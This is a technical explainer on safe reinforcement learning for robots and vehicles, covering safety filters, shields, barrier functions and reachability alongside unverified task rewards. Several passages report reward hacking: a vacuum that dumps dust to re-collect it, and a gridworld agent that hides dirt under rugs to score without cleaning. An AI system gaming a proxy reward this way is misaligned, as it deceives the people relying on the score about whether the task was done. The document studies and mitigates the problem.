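# Verified Safety Constraints with Unverified Task Rewards in Physical Control

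## A proved safety limit and an unproved task reward

Reinforcement learning produces a controller by trial and error. A machine acts, a program scores the result with a number called the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the machine's behaviour to raise the score. Engineers who use the method on robots, vehicles and industrial plant often build the controller in two parts. One part comes with a mathematical proof that the machine stays out of a listed set of dangerous states. The other part learns the task from a reward that someone wrote by hand or fitted to data without a proof that it is correct.

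Suppose a wheeled robot cleans an office at night, and a proof shows that it never hits an obstacle. It earns one point for every gram of dust that a sensor in its intake records. The owner wants clean floors, and on most nights the grams recorded are a fair measure of that, but they don't have to be. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) credits Russell and Norvig with the example of a vacuum cleaner that ejects the dust it has collected so that it can collect more. The office robot could do the same until morning and earn a record score without hitting an obstacle.

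### The task half: policies, returns and two kinds of reward

The standard model of such a machine is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states (where the robot is, how fast it moves, where the dust is), a set of actions (wheel speeds, suction, opening the dust flap), the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for taking a given action in a given state. A policy is a rule that picks the action in each state. The return of one run is the sum of its rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes earlier rewards count more. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

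The task reward is the number that training maximises. It is also a proxy reward, because it stands in for the true reward, which measures what the designers want. Usually nobody has written the true reward down in full. For the robot, the proxy is grams recorded, while the true reward would cover how clean the floor is, and probably noise and scratched parquet as well. Reward hacking means gaining proxy reward in a way that lowers the true reward or fails to raise it. Cleaning robots have long been the standard example. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes one that earns reward for seeing no mess and so closes its eyes. Reward hacking is also an ordinary engineering problem. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a robot that triggers a sensor without completing its task, and advises engineers to log real task metrics separately from the training reward.

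*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally defines reward hacking. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the expected proxy return while lowering the expected true return. In the paper's example, a house has an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and cleaning each is worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner values the second outcome twice as highly. A proxy that counts both the attic and the bedroom still omits the kitchen, but it allows no such reversal. Omissions cause no reversal as long as everything omitted is worth no more in total than any single thing the proxy includes.

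Under this definition, a reversal only has to be possible, and training may or may not find it. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) describes a small simulation in which training did find it. The agent moves around a grid of 25 squares containing four units of dirt and a bin. The sensor counts squares that do not look dirty, so covering dirt with a rug scores as well as removing it, while the true reward counts only dirt delivered to the bin. After 500 practice runs on the sensor score, the agent's final policy scored 23 points out of a possible 24 and delivered no dirt. A hand-written policy that takes dirt to the bin averaged 23.9 points and 3.6 units delivered over 20 random layouts, so the sensor score barely separates the two policies. Osei built the loophole in deliberately and trained on a single layout, so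 the experiment shows that this can happen but not how common it is.

### The safety half: specification, envelope and filter

The safety specification lists the states or events that must never occur. For the robot, the only requirement is that the gap to the nearest obstacle never reaches zero. Computer scientists call a requirement that something bad never happens a safety property, and a requirement that something good eventually happens a liveness property. The collision rule is a safety property, so a robot that stays on its charger all night satisfies it without cleaning anything.

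Checking only whether the robot currently meets the specification would stop it too late. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) explains that the basic difficulty of safety-critical control is that actions which violate nothing now can lead to states where failure is unavoidable. A robot that moves at half a metre per second and brakes at one metre per second squared needs 12.5 centimetres to stop. If it is still at full speed five centimetres from an obstacle, it has not hit anything yet, but a collision is already certain. The certified envelope excludes such states because it contains only those from which a proof shows, under stated assumptions, that suitable actions will satisfy the specification for all future time.

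Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020), in *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, use a theorem prover to establish conditions like this stopping-distance one for agents that observe through camera images. Their guarantee holds only if the object detector locates every relevant object to within a known error, the agent starts in a safe state and always has a safe action available, and the models of its motion and control choices include everything that can really happen.

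At run time, a safety filter keeps the machine inside the envelope. The learned policy proposes an action at each control step. The filter passes the action if the machine will remain in the envelope and otherwise substitutes a safe one. Engineers call the filter a shield when they synthesise it from a finite-state model. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) defines the most permissive filter as one that intervenes only when an action would take the machine out of the largest possible safe set. The paper also treats the filter as part of the environment in which the agent learns. If the agent commands the machine to speed up towards a table leg, the filter makes it brake, and the agent receives the reward for braking. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses a learned filter without a proof. It keeps the same filter in training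 and in operation, so the policy encounters overrides early and learns strategies that seldom trigger them.

For the office robot, every one of these checks concerns position and speed. Opening the dust flap changes neither, so the filter passes it.

### Why designers split the problem

The most obvious reason is that the safety limit is easier to write down. In the system that Hunt and colleagues built, the safety specification takes the coordinates of the relevant objects and returns 1 for safe or 0 for unsafe. No comparable function exists for "clean well". Driving, a harder job, has the same problem. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) show that a full score would have to combine progress, travel time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear, the passengers' experience and the effects on everybody outside the car into one number. The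 weights would differ between regions and between the people affected, and the researchers found no established method for judging whether one such score is better than another. Cleaning a floor is simpler than driving, but the robot's owner would still have to decide how much a scratched board matters compared with a dusty corner.

A proof about motion can also be reused when the task changes. Earlier methods for learning under formal constraints assumed that the reward depended on the same symbolic description of the world as the safety rule. Hunt and colleagues objected that this requires extra labelled data and may not carry over to settings with similar hazards but quite different rewards, so they left the reward out of the safety model. The owner of the cleaning robot can likewise switch it from cleaning to delivering post without a new proof, provided the load does not lengthen its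 braking distance beyond what the model allows. Current work on legged and humanoid robots also keeps safety separate from the task reward, even where there is no proof. *FAITH* (2026) trains the task policy on an unmodified task reward through a learned filter, which changes how the environment responds to the policy's actions without adding a safety term to the objective.

The remaining reason is that a single reward that weighs harm against performance tends to be set wrong. Hunt and colleagues mention the difficulty of tuning a reward to hold the correct trade-off "between a pedestrian's life and battery efficiency", and published reward functions for driving show the same problem. Knox and colleagues examined ten papers closely, and nine gave enough detail to compare a car that stays parked with a car that drives halfway to its destination and crashes. Seven of the nine reward functions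 gave the crash the higher score. The researchers then calculated how often a car could crash before its expected score fell below that of a parked car. Even for the strictest function, that rate was about 2,000 times the estimated crash rate of a legally drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. These were research projects, one of them a racing game, so the figures are weak evidence about cars on sale. All eight teams that described their design process had tuned the reward by trial and error, which may explain the results.

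One could raise the penalty for a crash. The usual objection is that a heavy penalty teaches an unskilled learner never to move, so Knox and colleagues propose starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the driving improves. That may solve that problem, but it leaves a statistical one, which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016) analyzed for a car learning to overtake in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*.

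Suppose every ordinary trip scores between −1 and 1, an accident scores −r, and accidents occur with probability p. Accidents then lower the expected score by pr. If pr is tiny, a reckless policy that completes a few more overtakes scores higher. To hold accidents to a rate of p, the designer must therefore set r far above 1/p. For p = 10⁻⁹, that means a penalty well over a billion. The variance of the score grows roughly as pr², so a penalty of 10¹⁰ gives a variance near 10¹¹, compared with at most 1 from ordinary trips alone. A learning algorithm that estimates its next step from sampled trips would then get almost pure noise. It would also need about a billion trips, on average, to encounter one accident.

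Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concluded that hard constraints belong outside the learned part of the system. In their design, the learned policy chooses a target speed, a lane position and which cars to let pass, and a planner that does not learn turns those choices into a path under fixed safety rules. Others cannot reproduce their demonstration on merging traffic because it used proprietary software, so their argument depends more on the arithmetic than on the demonstration.

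Such a design still involves a trade-off between harm and performance, but the designers settle it in advance by deciding that no amount of dust justifies a collision. This approach suits harms they would never accept and can describe exactly.

### Hard constraints, budgets and penalties

Researchers use "constraint" for requirements of very different strength. The weakest is a penalty inside the reward. The program subtracts λ times a cost c, and the learner maximises r − λc. If the office robot earns one point per gram and loses 50 per collision, it gains 10 points by scraping along the radiator to reach a corner that holds 60 grams.

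A constrained Markov decision process tracks cost separately from reward. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) defines the learner's task as maximising expected return while keeping expected total cost at or below a budget d. If each collision has a cost of 1 and the budget is 0.1 per night, ignoring discounting, a robot that hits something every tenth night is within its limit, and a fleet of a thousand such robots has a hundred collisions a night. The usual solution methods turn the budget back into a penalty with an adjustable weight, λ. The algorithm raises λ when the cost exceeds the budget and lowers it when the cost is below the budget. The designer no longer has to choose the weight, but *FAITH* describes the resulting optimisation problem as unstable.

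A hard constraint means the machine must never enter a forbidden state on any run. Oh and colleagues write it as avoiding the failure set at all times with probability exactly 1, and they note that a budget on expected cost still permits rare catastrophes on individual runs. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) reports that most methods that learn safely during operation solve the budget version. *SB-TRPO* (2025) reports that when these budget methods are applied to problems that allow no violations, the resulting policies either break the constraint or perform the task very badly. Kushwaha and colleagues observe that hard constraints are difficult to learn and that engineers often enforce them with external safety filters. The word "hard" describes the requirement, not the evidence that a system meets it. *SB-TRPO*, for example, aims at zero cost "with high reliability", which is a weaker claim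 than a proof.

The gridworld with the rugs shows how the difference affects reward hacking. Osei defined a cost of 1 for each unit of dirt the agent covered and 1 for a unit still in its hands at the end. Every unit that raises the sensor score has then either gone to the bin or incurred a cost, so the gain in proxy reward equals the true reward plus the cost in every run. Training with a penalty of λ = 2 produced a final policy that covered nothing and delivered two of the four units, though it ended the run with a third unit undelivered. Recorded demonstrations of honest cleaning, which made up half of each training batch, also contributed to this result. A hard cap of K on the cost would give a firmer result, because the true reward in every run would be at least the proxy gain minus K. Osei derived that bound but did not train an agent under the cap.

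A hard constraint can therefore limit reward hacking directly when someone has identified the hack beforehand and forbidden it in the specification. The office robot's specification forbids collisions but does not mention the dust flap. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, makes the general point that an agent can satisfy every safety constraint and still hack the reward if the reward fails to capture the true objective. Still, a collision rule would block the movements that some hacks depend on. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes hacks that exploit a flawed scoring rule from hacks that exploit a poorly constrained environment, though it describes the boundary as fuzzy. A proved limit on motion adds a constraint to the environment but does not change the scoring rule.

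How much reward hacking does the proof rule out in any machine built like the cleaning robot, and what can still go wrong while the proof holds?

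## How the safety limit is computed, proved and enforced

Both answers depend on what the proof covers, and a braking problem is small enough to work through completely. A robot drives in a straight line towards an obstacle. Its computer sets an acceleration a, which the motors hold for at most T seconds before the computer sets it again. The motors can accelerate the robot at up to A and brake it at up to B. The robot's speed is v, and d is the measured distance to the obstacle minus the sensor's largest possible error. For example, a reading of 3.2 metres with an error of up to 0.2 metres gives d = 3. The safety specification is that d stays above zero.

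### A braking rule and its proof

Hunt and colleagues state problems of this kind in differential dynamic logic, a logic for machines whose computers decide at intervals while the physics runs on continuously. The formula to prove is

init → [(ctrl; plant)*] safe

Here ctrl is one decision of the controller, and plant is the motion that follows it, written as differential equations. The semicolon means "and then", the star means any number of repetitions, and the square brackets mean "after every possible run". If the robot starts in a state that satisfies init, it will therefore satisfy safe at all later times, however often it decides and moves. For the braking robot, the four parts are:

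| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| init | v ≥ 0 and d > v²/2B, so the robot has room to stop |
| ctrl | pick any a between −B and A that passes a test, the guard |
| plant | d′ = −v and v′ = a for at most T seconds, with v never below zero |
| safe | d > 0 |

The guard must leave enough room for the worst sequel to a choice of a: the robot holds a for the full T seconds and then has to brake as hard as it can. During the T seconds it covers vT + aT²/2 and reaches the speed v + aT. Braking from that speed takes another (v + aT)²/2B. The guard is therefore

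d > vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/2B

Multiplying by 2B and collecting terms turns this into 2Bd > v² + (a + B)(aT² + 2Tv). Hunt and colleagues use the same condition, although their printed example contains a sign error.

Take a robot that moves at 3 m/s, brakes at up to B = 4 m/s² and decides every half second.

| Acceleration (m/s²) | Distance in the cycle (m) | Speed afterwards (m/s) | Braking distance (m) | Gap must exceed (m) |
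|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 1.75 | 4 | 2.00 | 3.75 |
| 0 | 1.50 | 3 | 1.125 | 2.625 |
| −4 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.125 | 1.125 |

With a gap of 3 metres, the robot may coast but may not accelerate at 2 m/s². Setting the two sides of the guard equal gives a² + 16a − 12 = 0, so the maximum allowed acceleration is about 0.72 m/s².

The proof is by induction over control cycles. It needs a loop invariant, which is a condition that holds at the start, implies safety and remains true after every cycle. The stopping condition d > v²/2B holds at the start because it is part of init, and it implies d > 0. To show that it remains true after a cycle, suppose the robot holds acceleration a for t seconds and then brakes fully. The distance it needs, vt + at²/2 + (v + at)²/2B, changes with t at the rate (v + at)(1 + a/B). That rate is never negative while the robot moves forward and a is at least −B, so the distance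 is greatest at t = T, and the guard has already checked that case. The robot can therefore still stop in time at its next decision, and the same argument applies to the next cycle.

The certified envelope is the set of states with d > v²/2B. Full braking is always available in these states, because setting a = −B reduces the guard to 2Bd > v², which is the same condition.

The guard needs one more clause, for when the robot stops before the cycle ends. In that case v + aT is negative, and the formula includes backward motion that does not happen. At 1 m/s with a = −3 m/s², the robot stops after a third of a second and 16.7 centimetres, but the guard requires only 15.6. A gap of 16 centimetres would therefore pass the test and end in a collision. The added clause requires d > v²/(−2a) whenever v + aT is below zero. A sound theorem prover cannot certify the guard without it, which is a good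 reason to use a prover even when the problem looks this easy. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents a similar model of a train that must stop before the end of its permitted track. The train's driver chooses only between full braking and full acceleration, so this case never arises.

Once the proof is complete, the guard can serve as a safety filter. It is an inequality involving quantities the robot already measures, so a program can check it for each action the policy proposes. When an action fails, Hunt and colleagues' system picks a replacement at random from the actions that pass.

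A fixed guard must be set for the weakest brakes the robot might have. Feng and colleagues replace such constants with bounds that the robot tightens as it gathers measurements. In one of their models, the real acceleration is θ times the commanded one plus an offset φ, with θ and φ unknown beforehand. If θ is known to be at least 0.8 and φ at most 0.2, the guaranteed braking rate is 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 = 3 m/s², and the robot needs 1.5 metres to stop from 3 m/s. If measurements raise the first bound to 0.95 and lower the second to 0.05, the distance falls to 1.2 metres. The prover checks that tighter bounds can only enlarge the envelope, so tightening them never puts the robot outside it. However, the guarantee becomes probabilistic, because noisy measurements can produce wrong bounds.

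*Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) extends proofs in this logic to more realistic robots, which steer among moving obstacles with imperfect sensors and motors. Separate liveness proofs show that the safety rules leave the robot enough freedom to reach a goal and pass an intersection.

### Computing the largest envelope

A simple formula gives the safety envelope for a car that only brakes in a straight line, but no formula that simple exists for a car that can also steer. An engineer who guesses one will probably forbid a good deal of safe driving.

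The general idea is a control-invariant set: a set of states in which, from every state, some choice of actions keeps the machine inside for ever. Many such sets can exist, and the largest one that avoids all forbidden states is the best envelope available. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability is a way to compute it. The engineer supplies equations of motion, limits on the controls and a function l(x) that measures how far state x is from failure, with negative values for failure itself. The computer then looks for the value

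V(x) = the largest minimum of l that any sequence of controls can secure, starting from x

It finds V by dynamic programming. In discrete time, V(x) is the smaller of l(x) and the best V reachable in one step, and the program applies this rule until the values settle. The largest envelope consists of all states where V is at least zero. For the braking robot, V is d − v²/2B, the gap left after an emergency stop. At a speed of 3 m/s and a distance of 3 metres, V is 1.875 metres.

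The computation produces a fallback policy as well as an envelope, because the control that raises V fastest is the best escape. A filter can let the task policy run until V reaches zero, then apply that control. This is the most permissive filter, but Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* that it can make the machine jerk back and forth if the task policy keeps pushing towards the boundary.

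The method becomes impractical as the number of state variables grows. Wang and colleagues compute the envelope of a small car on a race track using five variables: two position coordinates, heading, speed and turning rate. Their grid has 122 × 82 × 72 × 13 × 17 points, or about 159 million. A sixth variable with 50 values would bring it to nearly eight billion. They put the practical limit on standard hardware at about six variables, while *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) puts it at five. A humanoid robot has dozens of variables. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017) reviews ways to ease the problem. Wang and colleagues mention breaking the system into smaller parts as one option, though this takes extra design work.

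### Barrier functions

A control barrier function avoids the grid. The engineer looks for a formula h(x) that is positive inside the envelope and zero on its edge, and for which some permitted control always satisfies

ḣ ≥ −α(h)

where ḣ is the rate of change of h, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, for example γh with a positive constant γ. The machine may use up its safety margin quickly when the margin is large, but must stop using it up at the edge. At every control step, the filter finds the permitted control closest to the one the task policy proposed. If the control enters the equations of motion linearly and its limits are linear too, this is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve in real time.

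In the braking problem, h = d − v²/2B works. Its rate of change is −v(1 + a/B). At 3 m/s and 3 metres, with γ = 2 per second, the condition allows accelerations up to 1 m/s². With γ = 1, it requires braking at 1.5 m/s² or harder. By choosing γ, the engineer sets how early the filter starts to slow the robot. But the condition assumes that the filter acts continuously. If the robot held an acceleration of 1 m/s² for half a second, it would need 3.16 metres in total to stop, more than the 3 metres available. Wang and colleagues note that a machine with a digital controller needs a check on what happens between samples.

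The hard part is finding h. The gap d does not work because its rate of change, −v, does not contain the acceleration. A common repair, the high-order barrier function, adds a second condition on speed. With a constant of 2, that condition is v ≤ 2d, which does not account for the braking limit. A robot moving at 6 m/s, 3 metres from the obstacle, satisfies it but needs 4.5 metres to stop. Wang and colleagues found the same fault on their race track, where the set built in this way contained many states from which the car could not stay safe. A proof based on a barrier function therefore holds only if someone has checked the function's condition with the real control limits.

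### Checking an escape manoeuvre

Another family of filters uses simulation instead of describing the envelope. The engineer supplies a backup manoeuvre, such as braking to a halt, and a small set of states in which the manoeuvre can keep the machine safe for ever, such as standing still away from obstacles. Before each action, the filter simulates the task policy for a short time, followed by the backup manoeuvre. It allows the action if the simulated path avoids every forbidden state and ends in the small set. The braking guard is a check of this type, solved in advance with a formula.

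*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares three versions. Model predictive shielding tests a single plan, in which the task policy runs for one control step and the backup then takes over. Gatekeeper tries many times for switching to the backup and commits to the latest one that works. Backup control barrier functions use the simulated backup to define a margin and solve a quadratic program to keep that margin positive, so the machine doesn't have to carry out the backup in full.

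All three can be too cautious, because they test safety using the backup rather than what the task policy would do next. Suppose a robot is two metres from a pillar and its policy is about to steer around it. After one control step the robot would be halfway through the turn, and braking in a straight line from there might make it hit the pillar, so model predictive shielding takes over. Gatekeeper can also test switching to the backup after the turn, when the way ahead is clear, and let the policy continue. The review proves that gatekeeper lets the policy continue in every state where model predictive shielding does. Gatekeeper searches only a limited horizon, though, so the length of that horizon affects how often it intervenes.

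These filters work on machines with too many variables for a grid and respect limits on the controls, but they need a good backup. Wang and colleagues' race car must keep moving at 0.1 m/s or faster, so their backup slows it to near that speed while steering it away from the edge of the track.

A single simulated path is also only as reliable as its forecast. Set-based reachability replaces the path with a region containing every position the machine could reach under bounded disturbances. If the region avoids all obstacles, so does the machine, for any disturbance within those bounds. *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, 2024) uses this method to check the actions of cars and ships controlled by reinforcement learning as they move. Checking the trained policy beforehand would require listing every possible traffic situation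 and repeating the work after each update. The main drawback is that the regions contain some states the machine could never reach, and over long horizons this excess can build up until the filter rejects safe plans.

### Shields for finite models

When the world can be described by a finite list of states, a program called a model checker can examine them all. The engineer models the world as a Markov decision process and marks the unsafe states. For every state and action, the model checker computes the probability of eventually reaching an unsafe state if the machine takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield stores these risks in a table and blocks actions whose risk is too high. The threshold is called δ, but papers use the letter in opposite ways.

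Suppose a warehouse robot at a crossing can wait, creep forward or drive on, with risks of 0.2, 1 and 4 percent. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) uses an absolute threshold and allows an action if its risk is at most δ. With δ = 0.02, the robot may wait or creep. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) uses a relative threshold and allows an action if δ times its risk is no more than the risk of the safest action. With δ = 0.1, this rule allows the same two actions. Raising δ to 0.5 makes the relative shield stricter, so the robot may only wait, whereas the absolute shield would let it drive on at that value. The relative shield always allows the safest action. If every action exceeds the absolute threshold, the absolute shield falls back on the least risky ones.

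A threshold above zero limits the risk of each decision separately, assuming the machine acts as safely as possible afterwards, so the total risk can grow over many decisions. If the robot creeps through a hundred crossings with an independent 1 percent risk of collision at each, its chance of at least one collision is about 63 percent. Only a threshold of exactly zero gives a hard constraint, and only where the machine can meet it.

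Engineers have rarely used shields, partly because the software was awkward. Pranger and Könighofer built TEMPESTPY, a Python library that computes a shield and attaches it to a standard training program in a few lines of code. It can treat other moving agents as opponents who try to cause an accident, so the computed risk covers the worst they could do. In a test on a grid with slippery tiles next to lava, agents trained with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 fell in only a few times, while unshielded agents kept falling in throughout training. The library can generate the model itself for Pranger and Könighofer's own grid worlds, but users must supply one for any other environment. It also lists every state explicitly, which restricts it to small problems.

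### Making sure a safe action exists

A filter that rejects an action has to provide another one, and Hunt and colleagues assume that it always can. The braking robot meets that assumption because it can always brake fully, but the rules in a longer list can conflict. For example, if a robot must stay 50 centimetres from every wall and enters a corridor 90 centimetres wide, no action satisfies the rule.

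A specification is realizable if, for every input the environment can produce, the system has an output that satisfies the specification. In *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024) check realizability before deployment for robots with continuous positions and speeds. If the check fails, the engineer has to change the rules or the robot.

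Rules that refer to the past are harder to check. The researchers wanted their robot to avoid circling, so they forbade it to revisit a region within a set number of steps. Such a rule would naturally refer to the previous position, which itself depends on the one before. If these references can go back without limit, no algorithm is guaranteed to finish the check. The researchers therefore rewrote the rule to predict the next region from the present position and action. The prediction carries the same information for this purpose, and the check always finishes, provided that the relevant motion is deterministic. Since actions are continuous, their shield can also choose the safe action closest to the one the policy proposed.

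A well-trained policy may still need such a shield. In their navigation task, the robot without one reached its target in 98.1 percent of runs and collided in 1.2 percent, and further training did not bring the collision rate to a steady zero.

### How strong the guarantees are

Krasowski sorts methods for safe learning by whether they offer soft constraints, probabilistic guarantees or hard guarantees. A penalty in the reward is a soft constraint. A shield with a positive threshold and the adaptive bounds of Feng and colleagues give probabilistic guarantees. The braking proof, a verified barrier function and a backup check that covers every disturbance in the model give hard guarantees. These guarantees all depend on the model being right. For example, a wet floor that halves the braking rate would invalidate the braking proof.

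Hamilton–Jacobi theory describes the exact value function, while computing it on a grid gives an approximation. This approximation converges to the exact function as the grid becomes finer, but a strict proof has to add a margin for the remaining error.

A neural network trained to approximate V or h is only a candidate for a safety certificate until someone verifies it. Neural networks are attractive because they scale to problems that grids cannot handle, such as the uses Oh and colleagues list in robot walking, manipulation, air traffic control and high-speed car racing. But a certificate requires an inequality to hold at every state in the envelope, and training only makes it hold approximately at the states sampled. A network that is accurate on average may still be wrong by ten centimetres at the edge of the envelope, where an error of that size determines whether the robot can stop.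 *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* uses a tool called DeepReach to learn an approximate safe set with a neural network, and sets out to add a formal assurance afterwards.

### The reward is absent from the formula

The proved formula for the braking robot contains the gap, the speed, the acceleration, the time and the limits A, B and T, but no reward. The controller, ctrl, appears only as an instruction to pick any acceleration that passes the guard, and the square brackets cover every possible choice. The theorem therefore holds whether a trained network, a random number generator or a person with a joystick makes that choice, and whatever they are trying to achieve.

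The office robot that dumps its dust and collects it again is another example. If it makes the same movements as a robot that cleans properly, the two runs are identical in the formula, so the guard permits both.

The other methods also leave out the reward. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability starts from the distance to failure, a barrier function depends on the machine's state, and a rollout filter checks where the backup leads. The task policy may influence which action gets tested, but the test doesn't use the policy's score. *Human-AI Safety* describes safety filters as meant for any autonomous task policy. Oh and colleagues prove that, with a perfect filter and a safe start, the machine stays in the envelope under every sequence of policies that any learning algorithm produces.

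Designers also have a practical reason to leave rewards out of the safety model. In the models that Jansen and colleagues use, a robot earns rewards by passing certain points, and some rewards can be earned only once, so a model with rewards must record which ones remain. Fifty such rewards have 2⁵⁰ combinations, about a thousand trillion, for every arrangement of the robot and the other traffic. Which rewards remain doesn't affect whether two vehicles collide, so the researchers drop that information. In their experiments, the safety model was at least ten orders of magnitude smaller than the full one, which made model checking feasible.

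The theorem therefore gives the same guarantee however well or badly the reward is written, as long as the theorem's assumptions hold. The liveness proofs for ground robots show that the same logic can also prove some facts about the task, such as that a robot can reach a given position. To prove that the floor gets clean, someone would have to add the dust, the flap and the floor to the model and define "clean" in terms of them.

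## How a reward is optimised inside the limit

The safety proof leaves out the reward, but the safety filter still affects how the machine learns its task because it changes some of the actions that earn the reward. For example, the braking robot from earlier is moving at 3 m/s with a gap of 3 metres. It can brake at up to 4 m/s² and accelerate at up to 2 m/s², and it earns one point for every metre it covers.

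### One step of training

1. The policy reads the state and proposes an acceleration of +2.
2. The filter rejects +2 and substitutes the nearest acceleration that the guard allows, about +0.72.
3. The robot holds +0.72 for half a second and covers 1.59 metres.
4. The reward program scores what the robot did, which earns 1.59 points.
5. The learning algorithm stores a record of the step and uses it to adjust the policy.

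When the robot carries out a different action from the one the policy proposed, either can be stored in the training record. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) compares the options. The simplest is to store the proposed action, +2, with the reward for the executed one. The data then match the policy that produced them, as on-policy algorithms require, because these learn only from the current policy's own choices. Storing the executed action, +0.72, assigns the reward to the movement that earned it, but the policy might almost never have chosen that action. This method therefore suits off-policy algorithms, which can learn from other controllers' choices. In the paper's tests, storing the executed action helped when the filter picked the nearest safe action and hurt when it picked a random one, which is usually further from anything the policy would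 have done.

### Replacement, projection and masking

Filters can correct an unsafe proposal in several ways. Suppose the robot has only three options, and its policy chooses braking at 4 m/s² with probability 20 percent, coasting with 30 percent and accelerating at 2 m/s² with 50 percent. Only acceleration is unsafe here. The methods distribute its 50 percent differently:

| | Brake | Coast | Accelerate |
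|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's proposals | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Random replacement | 45% | 55% | 0 |
| Replacement by emergency braking | 70% | 30% | 0 |
| Projection | 20% | 80% | 0 |
| Masking | 40% | 60% | 0 |

Replacement substitutes a safe action for the unsafe proposal, and the two need not be similar. The substitute can be random, as in Hunt and colleagues' system, or come from a fixed emergency controller. Random replacement makes the machine explore more widely because it tries every safe action more often. An emergency controller is easier to build because the filter needs only one known safe action.

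Projection picks the safe action closest to the policy's proposal, as the quadratic program that enforces a barrier function does. This puts the machine at the edge of what is allowed. After half a second at +0.72, the braking robot moves at 3.36 m/s with a gap of 1.41 metres, which is exactly its stopping distance, so it must now brake fully. Krasowski and colleagues saw this in their experiments, where a few unsafe proposals in a row quickly left the policy with very few safe actions. Small rounding errors also sometimes left the optimisation problem without a solution, so a projection filter needs a fallback.

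Masking removes the unsafe actions before the policy chooses. If the list of actions is short, the program sets the probabilities of the unsafe ones to zero and scales up the rest. Hunt and colleagues warn that this may interfere with training, because the program no longer samples from the policy's learned distribution. The learning algorithm can avoid the mismatch by using the masked probabilities in its updates. Masking is harder when actions are continuous. The formula that Krasowski and colleagues tested maps the full range of actions onto the safe range, but it works only if the safe range is a box with the same centre as the full range. If the safe actions form another shape, the designer has to fit such a box inside it and give up the safe actions outside the box.

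The researchers compared the three methods on balancing a pendulum and hovering a simulated quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. They used five learning algorithms with ten random seeds each. No filtered machine violated the specification, while the unfiltered ones still did after training had settled. On the quadrotor, random replacement earned the highest average reward and intervened much less often than projection. The researchers recommend projection only if an engineer already has a barrier function or a predictive controller to build it from. Both tasks are small and reward the machine for staying near a safe resting point, so the ranking may not hold where the best route runs close to a hazard.

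### Many unsafe proposals, one safe action

Projection can turn different proposed actions into the same safe action, a problem for learning that *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls action aliasing. In the braking example, proposals of +0.8, +1.5 and +2 all become +0.72. They lead to the same next state and earn the same reward, so the training data don't distinguish them.

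Now suppose the robot earns points for dust instead of distance, and collects the most dust by coasting. A policy that proposes +2 would score higher by proposing 0. Most learning algorithms find such improvements from a gradient, which measures how much the return changes when the proposal changes slightly. Lowering the proposal from +2 to +1.9 changes nothing, because the robot still accelerates at 0.72. The gradient is therefore zero, and the policy keeps proposing +2.

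With several controls, aliasing affects only some directions. If the robot also steers but the limit applies only to acceleration, the filter turns "accelerate at 2 and steer left" into "accelerate at 0.72 and steer left", so the learner can still find out whether steering left is better than steering right. In general, the filter removes the part of the proposal that points straight out of the safe set and keeps the part that runs along its edge. At a corner, where two limits meet, it can remove both parts.

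How much harm this does depends on where the engineer puts the filter. Many algorithms train a second network, called a critic, to estimate the long-run return of each action, then adjust the policy in the direction that raises the estimate. If the filter is part of the environment, the critic must learn from data that every proposal above +0.72 has the same value. A perfect critic's estimate would be flat there and give no gradient, but a real critic is approximate, and its estimate may still slope towards better actions. If the filter is the last layer of the policy, the algorithm computes the gradient through it. In the braking example, that layer outputs the smaller of a and 0.72, so its derivative is exactly zero above the limit, regardless of the critic's accuracy.

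Markgraf and colleagues tested both arrangements on a pendulum, a quadrotor, a point that steers around obstacles and a building's energy system, with seven training runs each. With TD3, an algorithm whose policy gives one fixed proposal per state, the two arrangements did about equally well on the pendulum. On the other three tasks, the filter in the environment clearly did better, and several runs with the filter in the policy never converged. Adding a training term that pulls unsafe proposals back towards the safe set fixed this. The improved version matched or beat the best version with the filter in the environment, but took 3 to 12 times as long to compute. For A2C, an algorithm that samples its proposals at random and whose critic rates states rather than actions, the researchers proved that both arrangements produce identical updates.

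Random replacement does not remove aliasing, since every unsafe proposal in a given state leads to the same random draw. But it makes unsafe proposals less attractive than the best safe one. With the distance reward, proposing +0.72 earns 1.59 points in that half second, while any higher proposal earns 1.29 on average. Hunt and colleagues chose random replacement partly for a similar reason. They expected the agent to avoid unsafe proposals because their results vary more, and expected that a fixed substitute would give it no reason to do so.

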